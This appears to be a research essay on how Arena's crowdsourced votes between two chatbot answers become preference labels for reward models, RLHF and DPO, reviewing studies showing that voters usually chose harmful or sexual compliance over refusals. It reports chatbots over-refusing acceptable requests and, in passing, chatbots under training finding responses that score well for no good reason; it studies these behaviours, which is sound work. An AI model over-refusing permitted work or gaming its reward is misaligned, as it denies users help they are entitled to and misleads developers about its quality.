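# Crowdsourced preference labels that favour harmful or sexual responses over refusals, and what they mean for safety training

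## How votes between two answers become training data

Developers train and rank chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. For example, a user might ask for an email that will trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. One chatbot writes the email, while the other politely declines and offers to explain how to spot such messages. If the user votes for the chatbot that wrote the email, the vote becomes a preference label, a record of which of two responses a judge chose. Developers can later train other chatbots on that label. On Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots and vote, people who asked for harmful or sexual content have usually voted for the chatbot that complied over one that refused.

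A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks. The refusal of the phishing email is an ethical refusal, one based on safety, law or propriety. Chatbots also decline because they lack an ability or information, such as when they cannot open a web page, and a vote against that kind of refusal is more or less a vote for a more capable model. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that was acceptable to answer, such as when a chatbot will not explain how to "kill" a frozen program.

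Developers train chatbots for helpfulness, which means doing what the user asks, and for harmlessness, which means not producing content that causes harm. Most prompts let a chatbot do both, but the phishing request does not. An over-refusal makes a chatbot less helpful without making it any less harmful, so a careful developer would want people to vote against it. However, once the site has stored the votes, a vote against an over-refusal looks identical to a vote against an ethical refusal.

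### How Arena collects votes

Arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, as it announced in January 2026, Arena. The procedure has changed little. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where users type whatever they like and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user votes for one answer, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

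Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades because so many different people could hardly share one grading rubric. Voters therefore get almost no criteria. In *How It Works*, Arena asks users to decide "which answer best fits your needs", and by that standard the person who wanted a phishing email voted correctly in choosing the answer that provided one.

Users can continue a conversation after they vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, explains that the same two models answer follow-up prompts until the user votes, and that the site then draws new ones. According to LMArena (2025), the site gives both new models the winning response as context. If a user votes for the phishing email and keeps going, the new models therefore see a conversation in which an assistant has already complied with a harmful request. This affects a minority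 of labels, since about 70% of the votes in the LMArena (2025) data were the first in their session.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also offers a direct chat with no voting. Chiang and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated moderation tool flagged 3% of requests in the early data as unsafe. If 3% of all votes so far also involved unsafe requests, which is a guess, that would be about 2.5 million labels.

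Outsiders can study only a small part of this. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, released 33,000 conversations with their votes in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). It tried to remove personal information but deliberately kept many conversations that the moderation tool had flagged, so that researchers could study safety. LMSYS lists training better models with RLHF (explained below) as a possible use, but warns against training dialogue agents on the data without suitable filtering. Without that filtering, the training data would include votes like the one for the phishing email.

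In May 2024 LMSYS (2024) released over 55,000 conversations for a contest to predict which response a user would prefer, with $100,000 in prizes. It suggested that the data could be one of the best testbeds for reward modelling, which uses the same kind of prediction to train models. The July 2025 release contains 140,000 conversations. Among smaller sets, *VisionArena* includes 30,000 voted comparisons of models that interpret images, and LMArena's *SearchArena* has about 24,000 records from models that search the web. Together, these sets amount to well under 1% of the votes Arena reports. Arena also shares some of its users' feedback directly with model developers.

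### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Each competitor gets a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a judge prefers one competitor to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose that the answer containing the phishing email scores 1.1 and the refusal scores 0. The difference is 1.1, σ(1.1) is about 0.75, and the formula predicts that three voters in four will choose the email. For a sense of how large that gap is, GPT-4 Turbo beat the much weaker Mixtral 8x7B at about the same rate in the early results of Chiang and colleagues. (The two models' shares there add up to one, so ties do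 not appear as a separate outcome.)

The basic formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a refusal has value only relative to the answer it was compared with. The formula also can't represent a vote that "both are bad", so whoever prepares the data has to decide what to do with such votes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of the 2025 release, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both bad" vote as 0.

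On the leaderboard the scores belong to chatbots, one number each. For training, developers need a score for each response, including responses that nobody has voted on. They get it from a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. They fit it to the stored labels by minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

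loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Chiang and colleagues minimise the same loss to rank chatbots, but they score models instead of responses. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the scores are the wrong way round. If a reward model initially scores the polite refusal 1 point above the email, it gives the user's vote for the email a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the gap, so that the email leads by 1 point, the loss falls to 0.31. Training also pushes the scores hardest where the prediction was most wrong, so a reward model that strongly favours refusals gets its largest corrections from votes like this one.

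With many votes on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share. If three in four votes go to the email, this happens at a gap of 1.1, as in the example above.

### From scores to a trained chatbot

RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Left to itself this goes badly, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was trained on, and a chatbot under enough pressure will find odd responses that score well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

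maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they assign to responses, and is zero when they agree exactly. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

The solution to this objective is to multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In the phishing example, suppose that only two responses are possible, that the starting model refuses 90% of the time, and that the email scores 1.1 higher than the refusal, the gap that results when three in four votes favour the email. With β at 1, the odds of compliance triple, and the chatbot writes the email 25% of the time instead of 10%. It writes the email half the time with β at 0.5, and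 more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1.

A 3-to-1 split among voters can therefore produce a chatbot that almost never gives the refusal a quarter of them preferred. Real training seldom goes that far, because developers stop early and usually mix in other data, some of it meant to preserve refusals, and because a chatbot has far more than two possible responses. But the penalty protects a refusal only to the extent that the starting model already tended to refuse and β is large enough to maintain that tendency.

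PPO and DPO are two ways of pursuing this objective. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those that score higher than expected more likely, limiting the size of each step. DPO (direct preference optimization) has no separate reward model. Because the best chatbot can be derived from the scores, DPO can work backwards and infer the scores from how much more or less likely each response has become since the start of training. It puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the chatbot on the labels directly, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A common default for β in DPO is 0.1. If the phishing email was labelled as the better response, DPO makes it more likely relative to the refusal, without a reward model in which a developer might have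 noticed the preference.

### What a label leaves out

No step in this chain records the voter's reason. For each vote in the 2025 release, LMArena's list of key fields includes the conversation, the outcome (one model, the other, a tie or both bad), counts of length and formatting, and tags for categories such as mathematics and creative writing. The list has no field for why the user chose or for whether a response was a refusal. The 2023 release included automated tags for offensive content, but those describe the conversation, not the motive for the vote.

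A user who asked for a birthday poem and picked the livelier of two rewarded better writing, while the phishing vote appears to reward willingness to do the task at all. Each vote becomes a chosen response and a rejected response, and training applies the same loss to both pairs. The user who cast the phishing vote may have had other reasons, such as finding the refusal preachy or needing a realistic example for security training. In the second case, the refusal was arguably a mistake.

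The reward model sees the prompt as well as the response, so it can treat requests for poems and requests for phishing differently. Given enough examples, it could learn that voters prefer lively poems and prefer compliance with phishing requests. But it cannot learn from the labels that a developer would want it to adopt the first preference and not the second.

LMArena stresses that its voters are unpaid and judge answers to their own prompts, and says they include subject-matter experts whom labelling firms could not hire. Having people judge answers to their own prompts is an advantage for programming questions, since the person with the bug knows whether the fix worked. For a harmful request it is closer to a disadvantage, because the only person judging the answer is the one who asked for it. Some of these people are just testing the chatbot's limits, but few are neutral about whether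 it complies.

Companies that pay annotators usually supply the prompts and give written instructions, which may tell annotators to prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous. These labels are expensive. LMSYS cites an estimate that Meta spent about 8 million dollars on preference data for its Llama 2 models. The labels also come from far fewer people than Arena's votes do. Chiang and colleagues count 143 people behind the 338,704 conversations in a well-known Anthropic preference dataset, or nearly 2,400 conversations each, compared with fewer than three per user on Arena in January 2024. A company can correct an annotator who keeps marking down good refusals, but nobody corrects Arena voters who do the same, and their votes are consistent with what the site asks of them.

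Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agree well with expert raters' votes. Although this is good evidence about votes in general, it is rather weak evidence about refusals. If flagged requests are 3% of the total, the crowd and the experts could disagree on every one of them and overall agreement would drop by at most three percentage points.

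## What voters chose when a chatbot refused

Studying how Arena's voters treat refusals requires separating the relevant votes from the many more about poems and programming. Two studies do this in different ways. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) counted how often refusals won, and *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often responses with toxic content won. Neither count isolates votes like the one for the phishing email, where harmful compliance beat an ethical refusal, because a refusal can lose to a harmless answer and a toxic response can beat something other than a refusal. Together, though, the two counts come fairly close.

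The two studies are probably not independent. Pasch's 57,477 comparisons appear to be the set that LMSYS released in May 2024 for its prediction contest, and Zeng and colleagues probably used many of the same votes. The chatbots therefore date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may refuse less often or more tactfully.

### How often refusals won

Pasch kept only conversations with a single user message, since a follow-up might be an attempt to persuade the chatbot to change its answer. This left 49,938 comparisons, or 99,876 responses. Pasch then searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model" and found about 6,700 pairs likely to contain a refusal. Pasch labelled both responses in 1,750 of these pairs by hand, sorting the 3,500 responses into five types.

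Normal responses answer the request. Ethical refusals decline it on ethical grounds, and what Pasch calls technical refusals decline it by citing a lack of ability or information. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention the same kinds of concern but attempt the task anyway. For example, one chatbot said that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formulas. A response that declines and offers an alternative still counts as a refusal, so the polite reply to the phishing request would be an ethical refusal even though it offered to explain how to spot such messages.

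Pasch then trained RoBERTa-Large, a small 2019 language model suited to classifying text, to assign these labels. Its labels matched the hand labels on 88% of the responses held back for testing, and Pasch used it to classify the whole dataset. Ties are a separate outcome in the rates below, so they lower the win rate.

| Type of response | Number | Win | Loss | Tie | Win when facing a normal response |
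|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst, with half the win rate of technical refusals. When the other chatbot gave a normal response, ethical refusals won one vote in 25.

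With ties left out, ethical refusals won about 14% of the decided votes, technical refusals 26% and normal responses 52%. The 2,655 ethical refusals produced roughly 1,350 losses and 210 wins, so a developer who discards ties gets more than six labels against refusing for every one in favour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a gap of about 1.8 between the two scores, compared with 1.1 when three voters in four choose the phishing email. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the gap to 0.9, which halves the preference that the reward model learns. A tie doesn't necessarily mean that the voter approved of the refusal, because Pasch has only three outcomes and votes that "both are bad" presumably count as ties.

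Raw win rates could mislead if the chatbots that refuse most are also worse in other ways. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controls for which chatbot wrote the response, which one it faced, the opponent's type of response, and the length of both responses and their similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal was associated with a win rate about 37 percentage points lower and a loss rate 32 points higher, and a technical refusal with a win rate 21 points lower. The 37 points can't be taken literally, because a normal response wins only 36% of the time and the regression is linear, with no floor at zero. The estimate is better read as showing that an ethical refusal eliminated nearly all of a chatbot's chance of winning, which agrees with the 4% in the table.

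GPT-4 Turbo, used as a second annotator, agreed moderately well with the hand labels (0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Pasch re-examined 50 of the disagreements and upheld the hand label in 49, though presumably not blind. A bigger worry is that ethical refusals made up 17% of the hand-labelled sample but under 3% of the whole dataset. With 87,000 normal responses in the dataset, mislabelling even a small share of them would put many in the refusal group. But this would make refusals look more popular than they were. If a tenth of the responses labelled as ethical refusals were actually normal responses that won 36% of the time, the true refusals won only about 5% of the time.

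Careless voting would also have raised the share of votes that refusals won. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) considers how Arena's rankings would change if some users voted apathetically, voted to promote a particular model, or chose arbitrarily between responses that were hard to tell apart. A user who clicks one of the four buttons at random picks the refusal a quarter of the time. Ethical refusals won only 4% of votes against normal responses, so at most about 16% of those votes can have been random, even if nobody sincerely preferred a refusal. Arbitrary choices between similar responses were probably rare too, because a refusal and a full answer are about the easiest pair on the site to tell apart.

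### Warnings, length and tone

Ethical disclaimers won slightly more often than normal responses, which Pasch thinks may be partly because some of them faced outright refusals. Against normal responses they won 27% of the time, and in the regression they cost about 7 points. Voters seem to mind a moral warning a little, as long as the answer comes with it. This counts against the idea that tone is what sinks refusals, since a disclaimer can be every bit as preachy. (Only about 100 of the hand-labelled responses were ethical disclaimers, so the classifier had little to learn this type from.)

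Partial compliance leaves out the details that could do harm. A disclaimer doesn't guarantee this, since a chatbot can warn the user about phishing and then write the entire email. Pasch's counts don't separate warnings with full answers from warnings with cautious ones, although survey respondents in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reacted most mildly to partial compliance and worst to direct refusal.

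Ethical refusals did much worse than technical ones, although neither gives users what they asked for. This is odd if tone hardly matters. Pasch's explanation is that people take a technical refusal as a limit of the system and an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. Another possible explanation is the quality of the competing answer. When one chatbot says it can't look up today's gold price, the other usually can't either, and its answer may be an obvious guess, whereas when one declines to write a phishing email, the other may have written a good one. The regression controls for whether the opponent answered but not for how good the answer was, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

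Longer refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate for ethical refusals, which would roughly double it. The same increase in similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of whether the refusal engages with the user's request, was associated with a 1.6-point gain. Pasch concludes that chatbots should explain their refusals and offer alternatives.

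The length result is weak support for that advice, though the advice may still be good. Across all responses, the same increase in length went with a win rate about 8 points higher, so the figure for refusals may only reflect voters' general preference for longer text. One standard deviation is also probably a lot of text for a refusal, because Pasch seems to have measured it over all responses, including essays and programs. Few refusals would be that much longer than the average refusal. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

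### Whether the refusals were mistaken

If most of these refusals were over-refusals, developers should welcome the votes against them. To check whether they were, Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged 796 prompts and passed the other 1,859, or 70%. The prompts it passed included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, where a refusal looks like a mistake.

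Ethical refusals also won less often on prompts that the tool passed than on prompts that it flagged. The win rates were 7% and 11% with ties counted, and 11% and 20% with ties left out. The 4-point difference is about three standard errors for samples of this size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Pasch takes it to mean that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate.

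This is evidence for over-refusal, but it is limited. A prompt that the tool passes is not necessarily acceptable to answer. Zeng and colleagues note that the tool misses many toxic prompts, and a request for a friendly email asking staff to confirm their passwords contains nothing openly offensive. More importantly, refusals of flagged prompts still lost about four times as often as they won. Ethical refusals trail normal responses by 28 points over the whole dataset (8% against 36%) and by 25 points on flagged prompts alone. If a flag marked exactly the requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, over-refusal would account for only about a tenth of the 28-point gap.

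Even the 4-point difference may have little to do with what voters accept. When a request is plainly harmful, the other chatbot is more likely to refuse as well. If both refuse, the voter has no answer to prefer, so these votes tend to be ties, with a few wins for each side. Pasch does not split the prompt categories by whether the other chatbot refused, but a rough calculation shows how much this could matter.

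Suppose voters have the same attitude to every prompt. An ethical refusal that faces an answer always wins 4% of the time, loses 62% and ties 34%. When both chatbots refuse, 60% of votes are ties and each refusal wins 20%. Only the 4% comes from Pasch, while the other numbers are guesses chosen to fit. Let s be the share of refusals that faced another refusal. Then, in percent:

win = 4(1 − s) + 20s

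loss = 62(1 − s) + 20s

The win rate for each kind of prompt determines s, which predicts the loss rate. For flagged prompts, a win rate of 11% gives an s of 44%, which predicts a loss rate of 44%. Pasch reports 43%. The table shows the same calculation for the other categories, some of which overlap because the tool can give one prompt several flags.

| Prompts that drew an ethical refusal | Number | Win | Loss | Tie | s needed | Predicted loss |
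|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 19% | 54% |
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| Illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% | 69% | 33% |
| Violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% | 6% | 59% |
| Harassment | 98 | 11% | 45% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Sexual | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% | 6% | 59% |
| Hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% | 81% | 28% |

The calculation comes within about two points in every category except hate, which is the smallest. The 15% win rate on illicit requests could come entirely from pairs in which neither chatbot helped, so voters may have been no more tolerant of refusals on illicit requests than on jokes. The calculation doesn't prove this, since guessed numbers can fit for the wrong reasons.

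The same reasoning also gives some support to the idea that chatbots were over-refusing. If both chatbots refuse the most dangerous requests, most of the votes against refusals come from requests that at least one chatbot answered, and many of these will be borderline. But some chatbots of that period answered almost anything, so the fact that one answered is weak evidence that a request was harmless.

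The 5% win rate for sexual prompts needs particular caution. It represents two wins in 42 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The sexual and violence rows also have identical win, loss and tie rates, and the row for illicit requests matches the one for violent illicit requests (199 cases, not shown). These matches could be a coincidence or a copying error. Other evidence suggests a separate preference for sexual content, but this table isn't enough to establish one.

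### Votes for toxic responses

Pasch's counts show that refusals lose, but not whether voters prefer harmful content. Zeng and colleagues addressed that question more or less by accident with EvalTree, their method for finding what a language model is bad at. A language model writes a phrase for the skill that each test prompt requires. An algorithm then groups prompts with similar phrases and divides each group into smaller ones until each contains a single prompt. Researchers can then rank chatbots within any group.

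Zeng and colleagues built such a tree from 44,230 Arena prompts, used the votes to rank 64 chatbots within each group, and looked for groups where strong chatbots ranked unexpectedly low. One group had the label "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". In it, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, two small open models that were much weaker overall.

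The label probably comes from how EvalTree describes skills. The language model that wrote the descriptions was given each prompt and a response from the strongest chatbot available for that prompt. If someone asked for abuse and the chatbot politely declined, the model would probably describe the skill as ethical communication. When Zeng and colleagues looked at the prompts, they found that many requested toxic content and that voters tended to choose the chatbots that provided it.

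OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 4.72% of all the prompts as toxic, but 19.50% of those in this group. Across all comparisons in which the tool flagged only one of the two responses, the flagged response won 50.89% of the votes and won or tied in 71.98%.

The flagged response won 50.89% of the time, well ahead of the unflagged response, which won 28.02% (100 − 71.98). The remaining 21.09% were ties. If the flagged content had made no difference, each side would have won about 39%. With ties left out, the flagged response won 64% of the time.

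This preference is much weaker than the one in Pasch's data, where ethical refusals lost more than six times as often as they won. Here the unflagged response lost less than twice as often as it won. Part of the reason must be that many unflagged responses were not refusals. A chatbot can answer a rude question helpfully without being rude, and some users will prefer that. Other users may have received toxic text they never asked for. So the 28% suggests that voters have no general liking for toxic content, and that they care more about whether the chatbot did what they asked.

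The preference was far stronger for the sensitive prompts. The flagged response won 86.84% of comparisons and won or tied 97.37%, so the unflagged response won 2.63%. Zeng and colleagues do not give the number of comparisons, but the percentages match a sample of 38 in which the flagged response won 33, tied four and lost one. Among samples smaller than about 370, only 38 and its multiples fit these percentages.

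If the number is 38, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%, which is still clearly above the overall 51%. But Zeng and colleagues found this group by searching a large tree for places where strong chatbots did badly, and such a search turns up extreme cases, some partly by luck. The overall figures are therefore a better guide to Arena as a whole. The group shows how lopsided the votes can become when many users ask for content that well-trained chatbots refuse.

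Refusals can also let a weak chatbot outrank a strong one, because the weaker one can win by answering a prompt that the stronger one refuses, even if the stronger one could have written a better answer. Suppose GPT-4 beats a small model 75% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 3% of the time when it refuses and the small model complies. The small model wins more often overall once such refusals exceed about 35% of prompts.

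The tool flagged only 19.50% of the group's prompts, so flagged requests alone would not be enough in this example. The tool may have missed many toxic requests, as Zeng and colleagues believe. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 may also have refused non-toxic requests, in which case over-refusal contributed to their low rank. Chance could also have affected their rank, because the group's votes were split among 64 chatbots. The effect on Arena's overall leaderboard is a separate question because sensitive prompts make up only a small part of it.

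### Motives, causes and missing voters

Pasch acknowledges that the votes do not show why users preferred one response to another. The results for disclaimers suggest that getting an answer matters more to users than avoiding a lecture, but they do not show what users wanted the answer for. Zhao, Rush and Goyal propose asking voters for a written reason to discourage careless votes. These reasons could also help distinguish voters who wanted a working phishing email from those who thought the refusal was silly.

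These comparisons don't isolate the effect of refusing on votes. Both responses are to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain which one wins. But the responses come from different chatbots, and a refusal also differs from an answer in length, tone and usefulness. A cleaner test would compare how users react when the same chatbot refuses a request and when it answers it.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals in logs of ordinary conversations, where users see one response at a time and do not vote. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same chatbot may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Among prompts with at least a slight moderation score, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of the 13 combinations of chatbot and dataset with enough data, seven showed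 a clear drop after a refusal. The drop ranged from about 3 percentage points for one set of GPT-4o conversations to 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six combinations showed no clear effect.

So a refusal can itself put users off, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the votes might suggest. One reason is that the two measures capture different things. A user who keeps typing after a refusal may be annoyed and trying again, and Kireyev attributes the one sizeable positive estimate, which was not statistically clear, to such persistent users. Arena's format probably matters too, because voters there often see the refusal beside the answer they could have had, which makes the refusal look worse than it would alone.

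Finally, the counts cover only people who chose to spend time comparing chatbots. The votes on refusals come only from those whose requests a chatbot declined, and possibly from a small number of them, since one persistent tester can cast dozens of votes. Kireyev groups conversations by user where the data allow it, to avoid treating one person's votes as those of many people. Pasch does not, so that study's margins of error are probably too narrow.

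People who think a chatbot should refuse to write phishing emails rarely ask for one, and the employees who would receive the email have no vote. The 4% win rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people support such refusals. Pasch recommends checking the votes against surveys of specific user groups and data from deployed products.

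## What an automated search of seven preference datasets found

Pasch set out to count refusals, and that count can't show whether voters care more about refusing than about, say, formatting, or whether people who label other datasets vote the same way. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find how paired responses differ, then checked which differences predicted the votes.

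Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including two Arena releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 conversations. Both came after the May 2024 set that Pasch appears to have used, so the votes and many of the chatbots are new. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming questions, because correctness would outweigh other preferences. Their percentages therefore describe Arena's more open-ended conversations, where refusals are probably more common than on the site as a whole.

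### How the method works

The method starts by converting each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but not in a form that a person can read. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable parts:

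e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

e_A and e_B are the embeddings of responses A and B. Each d is a direction, or feature, that the network learns from the dataset, and each z measures how far the pair differs in that direction. There are 32 features, and on average about four have a nonzero z for a given pair. Using up to 128 features made more of them redundant and did not improve predictions of the votes.

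If one feature is refusing, its z for the phishing request is positive when response A is the refusal, negative when response B is, and close to zero when both chatbots refuse or both write the email. This step doesn't use the votes. It only finds what a model could learn from the dataset, because votes can't show a preference about something on which the two responses never differ.

To name each feature, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature was especially strong and asked it to describe how the responses differed. They did this five times per feature with different samples. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then judged 300 other pairs using only the description, and they kept the description that led to the judgements most correlated with z. They dropped the feature if even the best correlation was not statistically significant. This left 22 of the 32 features for Arena.

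Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature separately, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The function σ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and ℓ, the difference in word count, controls for length. They leave out ties. To express the result in percentage points, they drop the pairs where z is zero, replace z with 1 when response A has more of the feature and 0 when response B does, and calculate the average change in A's predicted chance of winning.

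The change of −31 points for refusing is the gap between a response's chance of winning when it refuses and its chance when the other response refuses. Movva and colleagues shuffled which response was A, so the two chances should add up to about 100%. The refusing response therefore wins roughly 34.5% of decided votes, not the 19% you would get by subtracting 31 from 50, and its opponent wins 65.5%. In a Bradley-Terry model, that is a gap of about 0.64 between their scores.

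To check the features, Movva and colleagues compared their predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. They measured both by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features captured nearly everything about the votes that the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of annotators' choices, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789. The features leave out most of what drives those labels, so findings about HH-RLHF deserve less weight.

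Movva and colleagues stress that the effects are correlations and may not reflect voters' reasons. This caveat matters less for training, because a reward model also learns whatever correlates with the votes.

### What Arena's voters penalised

On Arena, refusing had a larger effect than any other feature. Only seven of the 22 features had a statistically clear effect, and Movva and colleagues class three of the five features with the largest effects as potentially unsafe.

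| Feature of the response | Change in win rate, ties left out | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing | +1 | 8% |
| Claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't | −3 | 9% |
| Gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8 | 4% |
| Contains no sexual or intimate description or role-play | −14 | 9% |
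| Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |

Ethical refusals won about 14% of decided votes in Pasch's study, compared with 34.5% here. One reason for the gap is that the refusal feature covers more than outright refusals. It is non-zero in 16% of pairs, but a language model acting as judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. The remaining pairs presumably involve something weaker, such as one response engaging less fully than the other.

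A rough calculation suggests that the two studies' results agree. If every explicit refusal activates the feature and votes in the other pairs split evenly, explicit refusals would have to win about 22% of decided votes to produce the overall figure of 34.5%. Pasch's ethical and technical refusals together won about 20%. The calculation ignores the adjustment for length, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no sign that voters had become much more tolerant of refusals.

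The 21 points for cautious framing are also compatible with Pasch, who found that ethical disclaimers lowered a response's win rate by only about 7 points. The 21 points are again the difference between a response's win rate when it has the feature and when its opponent does, so the cautious response is 10.5 points below an even split. Pasch counted ties, which made up nearly a third of votes on normal responses. Counting ties the same way shrinks the 10.5 points to about 7. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since cautious framing includes hypotheticals and attributing views to other people.

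The effect of one-sentence refusals seems surprisingly small, given the large effect of refusing in general. The adjustment for length may partly explain this. A one-sentence refusal is nearly always much shorter than the answer it is compared with, so the length term in the regression can account for much of how often it loses. One-sentence refusals are also rare, which makes the estimate imprecise.

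Responses that falsely claimed to be able to generate images, instead of admitting they could not, tended to win slightly less often, so voters did not reward every response that avoided a refusal. This fits the idea that people vote for responses that give them what they asked for, since a false claim produces no image.

### The requests behind the refusal feature

Movva and colleagues read the pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest to see what it was detecting. They report that one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Because every pair has a value for each feature, they could also find the votes behind the pattern, relabel them and recalculate the chatbots' rankings.

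All four printed examples are requests for fiction. Some of the material is merely crude, while some involves minors or abuse. Refusing the worst of these requests is hardly over-refusal, and a developer would want to keep votes against such refusals out of training. Reasonable developers could disagree about whether the chatbot should have declined the requests for crude humour. In the printed excerpts, some of the winning answers are much tamer than the requests.

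None of the four examples resembles the phishing request, where compliance would help someone harm a third party, but four extreme examples can't show how common such requests are. Movva and colleagues also don't split the refusal effect by type of request, so the 31 points combine votes against justified refusals, mistaken refusals and refusals for lack of ability. Pasch's check with the moderation tool is still better evidence of how votes divide among these kinds of refusal.

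### Whether voters prefer sexual content

The earlier counts did not show whether Arena's voters like sexual content for its own sake or only dislike refusals of sexual requests, and Pasch had too few such refusals to tell. In the automated search, the feature for containing no sexual or intimate description covers 9% of pairs, or thousands of comparisons. It carries a penalty of 14 points, meaning that the less sexual response won about 43% of decided votes and the more sexual one 57%.

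Movva and colleagues tested whether annotators preferred the more sexual response because the other was usually a refusal. They conclude that a dislike of refusals does not fully explain the preference. It persisted when they controlled for the refusal feature, and it did not change when they removed every pair in which a language model found an explicit refusal by either chatbot.

But another feature in the same table, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only 1 point, which is almost certainly indistinguishable from zero. If voters both liked explicit content and disliked refusals, this feature should have had one of the largest positive effects on Arena.

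The name may fit the feature badly. GPT-5 wrote it from pairs at the extreme end of the scale, while the 1-point effect comes from all pairs with a non-zero value, many of which may differ in some other way. The test for keeping a name is also lenient, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. This objection applies equally to the feature with the 14-point effect, and a more striking result alone is not a reason to trust that feature's name more.

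Another possibility is that both names are accurate and the features cover different situations. The 14 points could come mostly from romantic stories and role-play in which one chatbot wrote an intimate scene and the other wrote a chaste one. Removing explicit refusals would leave these pairs in place, because a chatbot that ends the scene early has partially complied, and the user may have voted for the answer that followed the instructions more fully. More explicit requests might produce a more even split if the chatbots willing to fulfil them wrote badly, but this is speculation and is hard to reconcile with how badly refusals do elsewhere.

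The method can't settle this, because the embeddings cover the responses but not the prompts, so an erotic story looks the same whether or not the user asked for it. Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, shows how leaving out the prompts can mislead. Its responses that emphasised environmental sustainability received a 34-point penalty, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompt. For example, a person who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event received advice about renting clothes to reduce waste. The annotators probably rejected these responses because they were off-topic.

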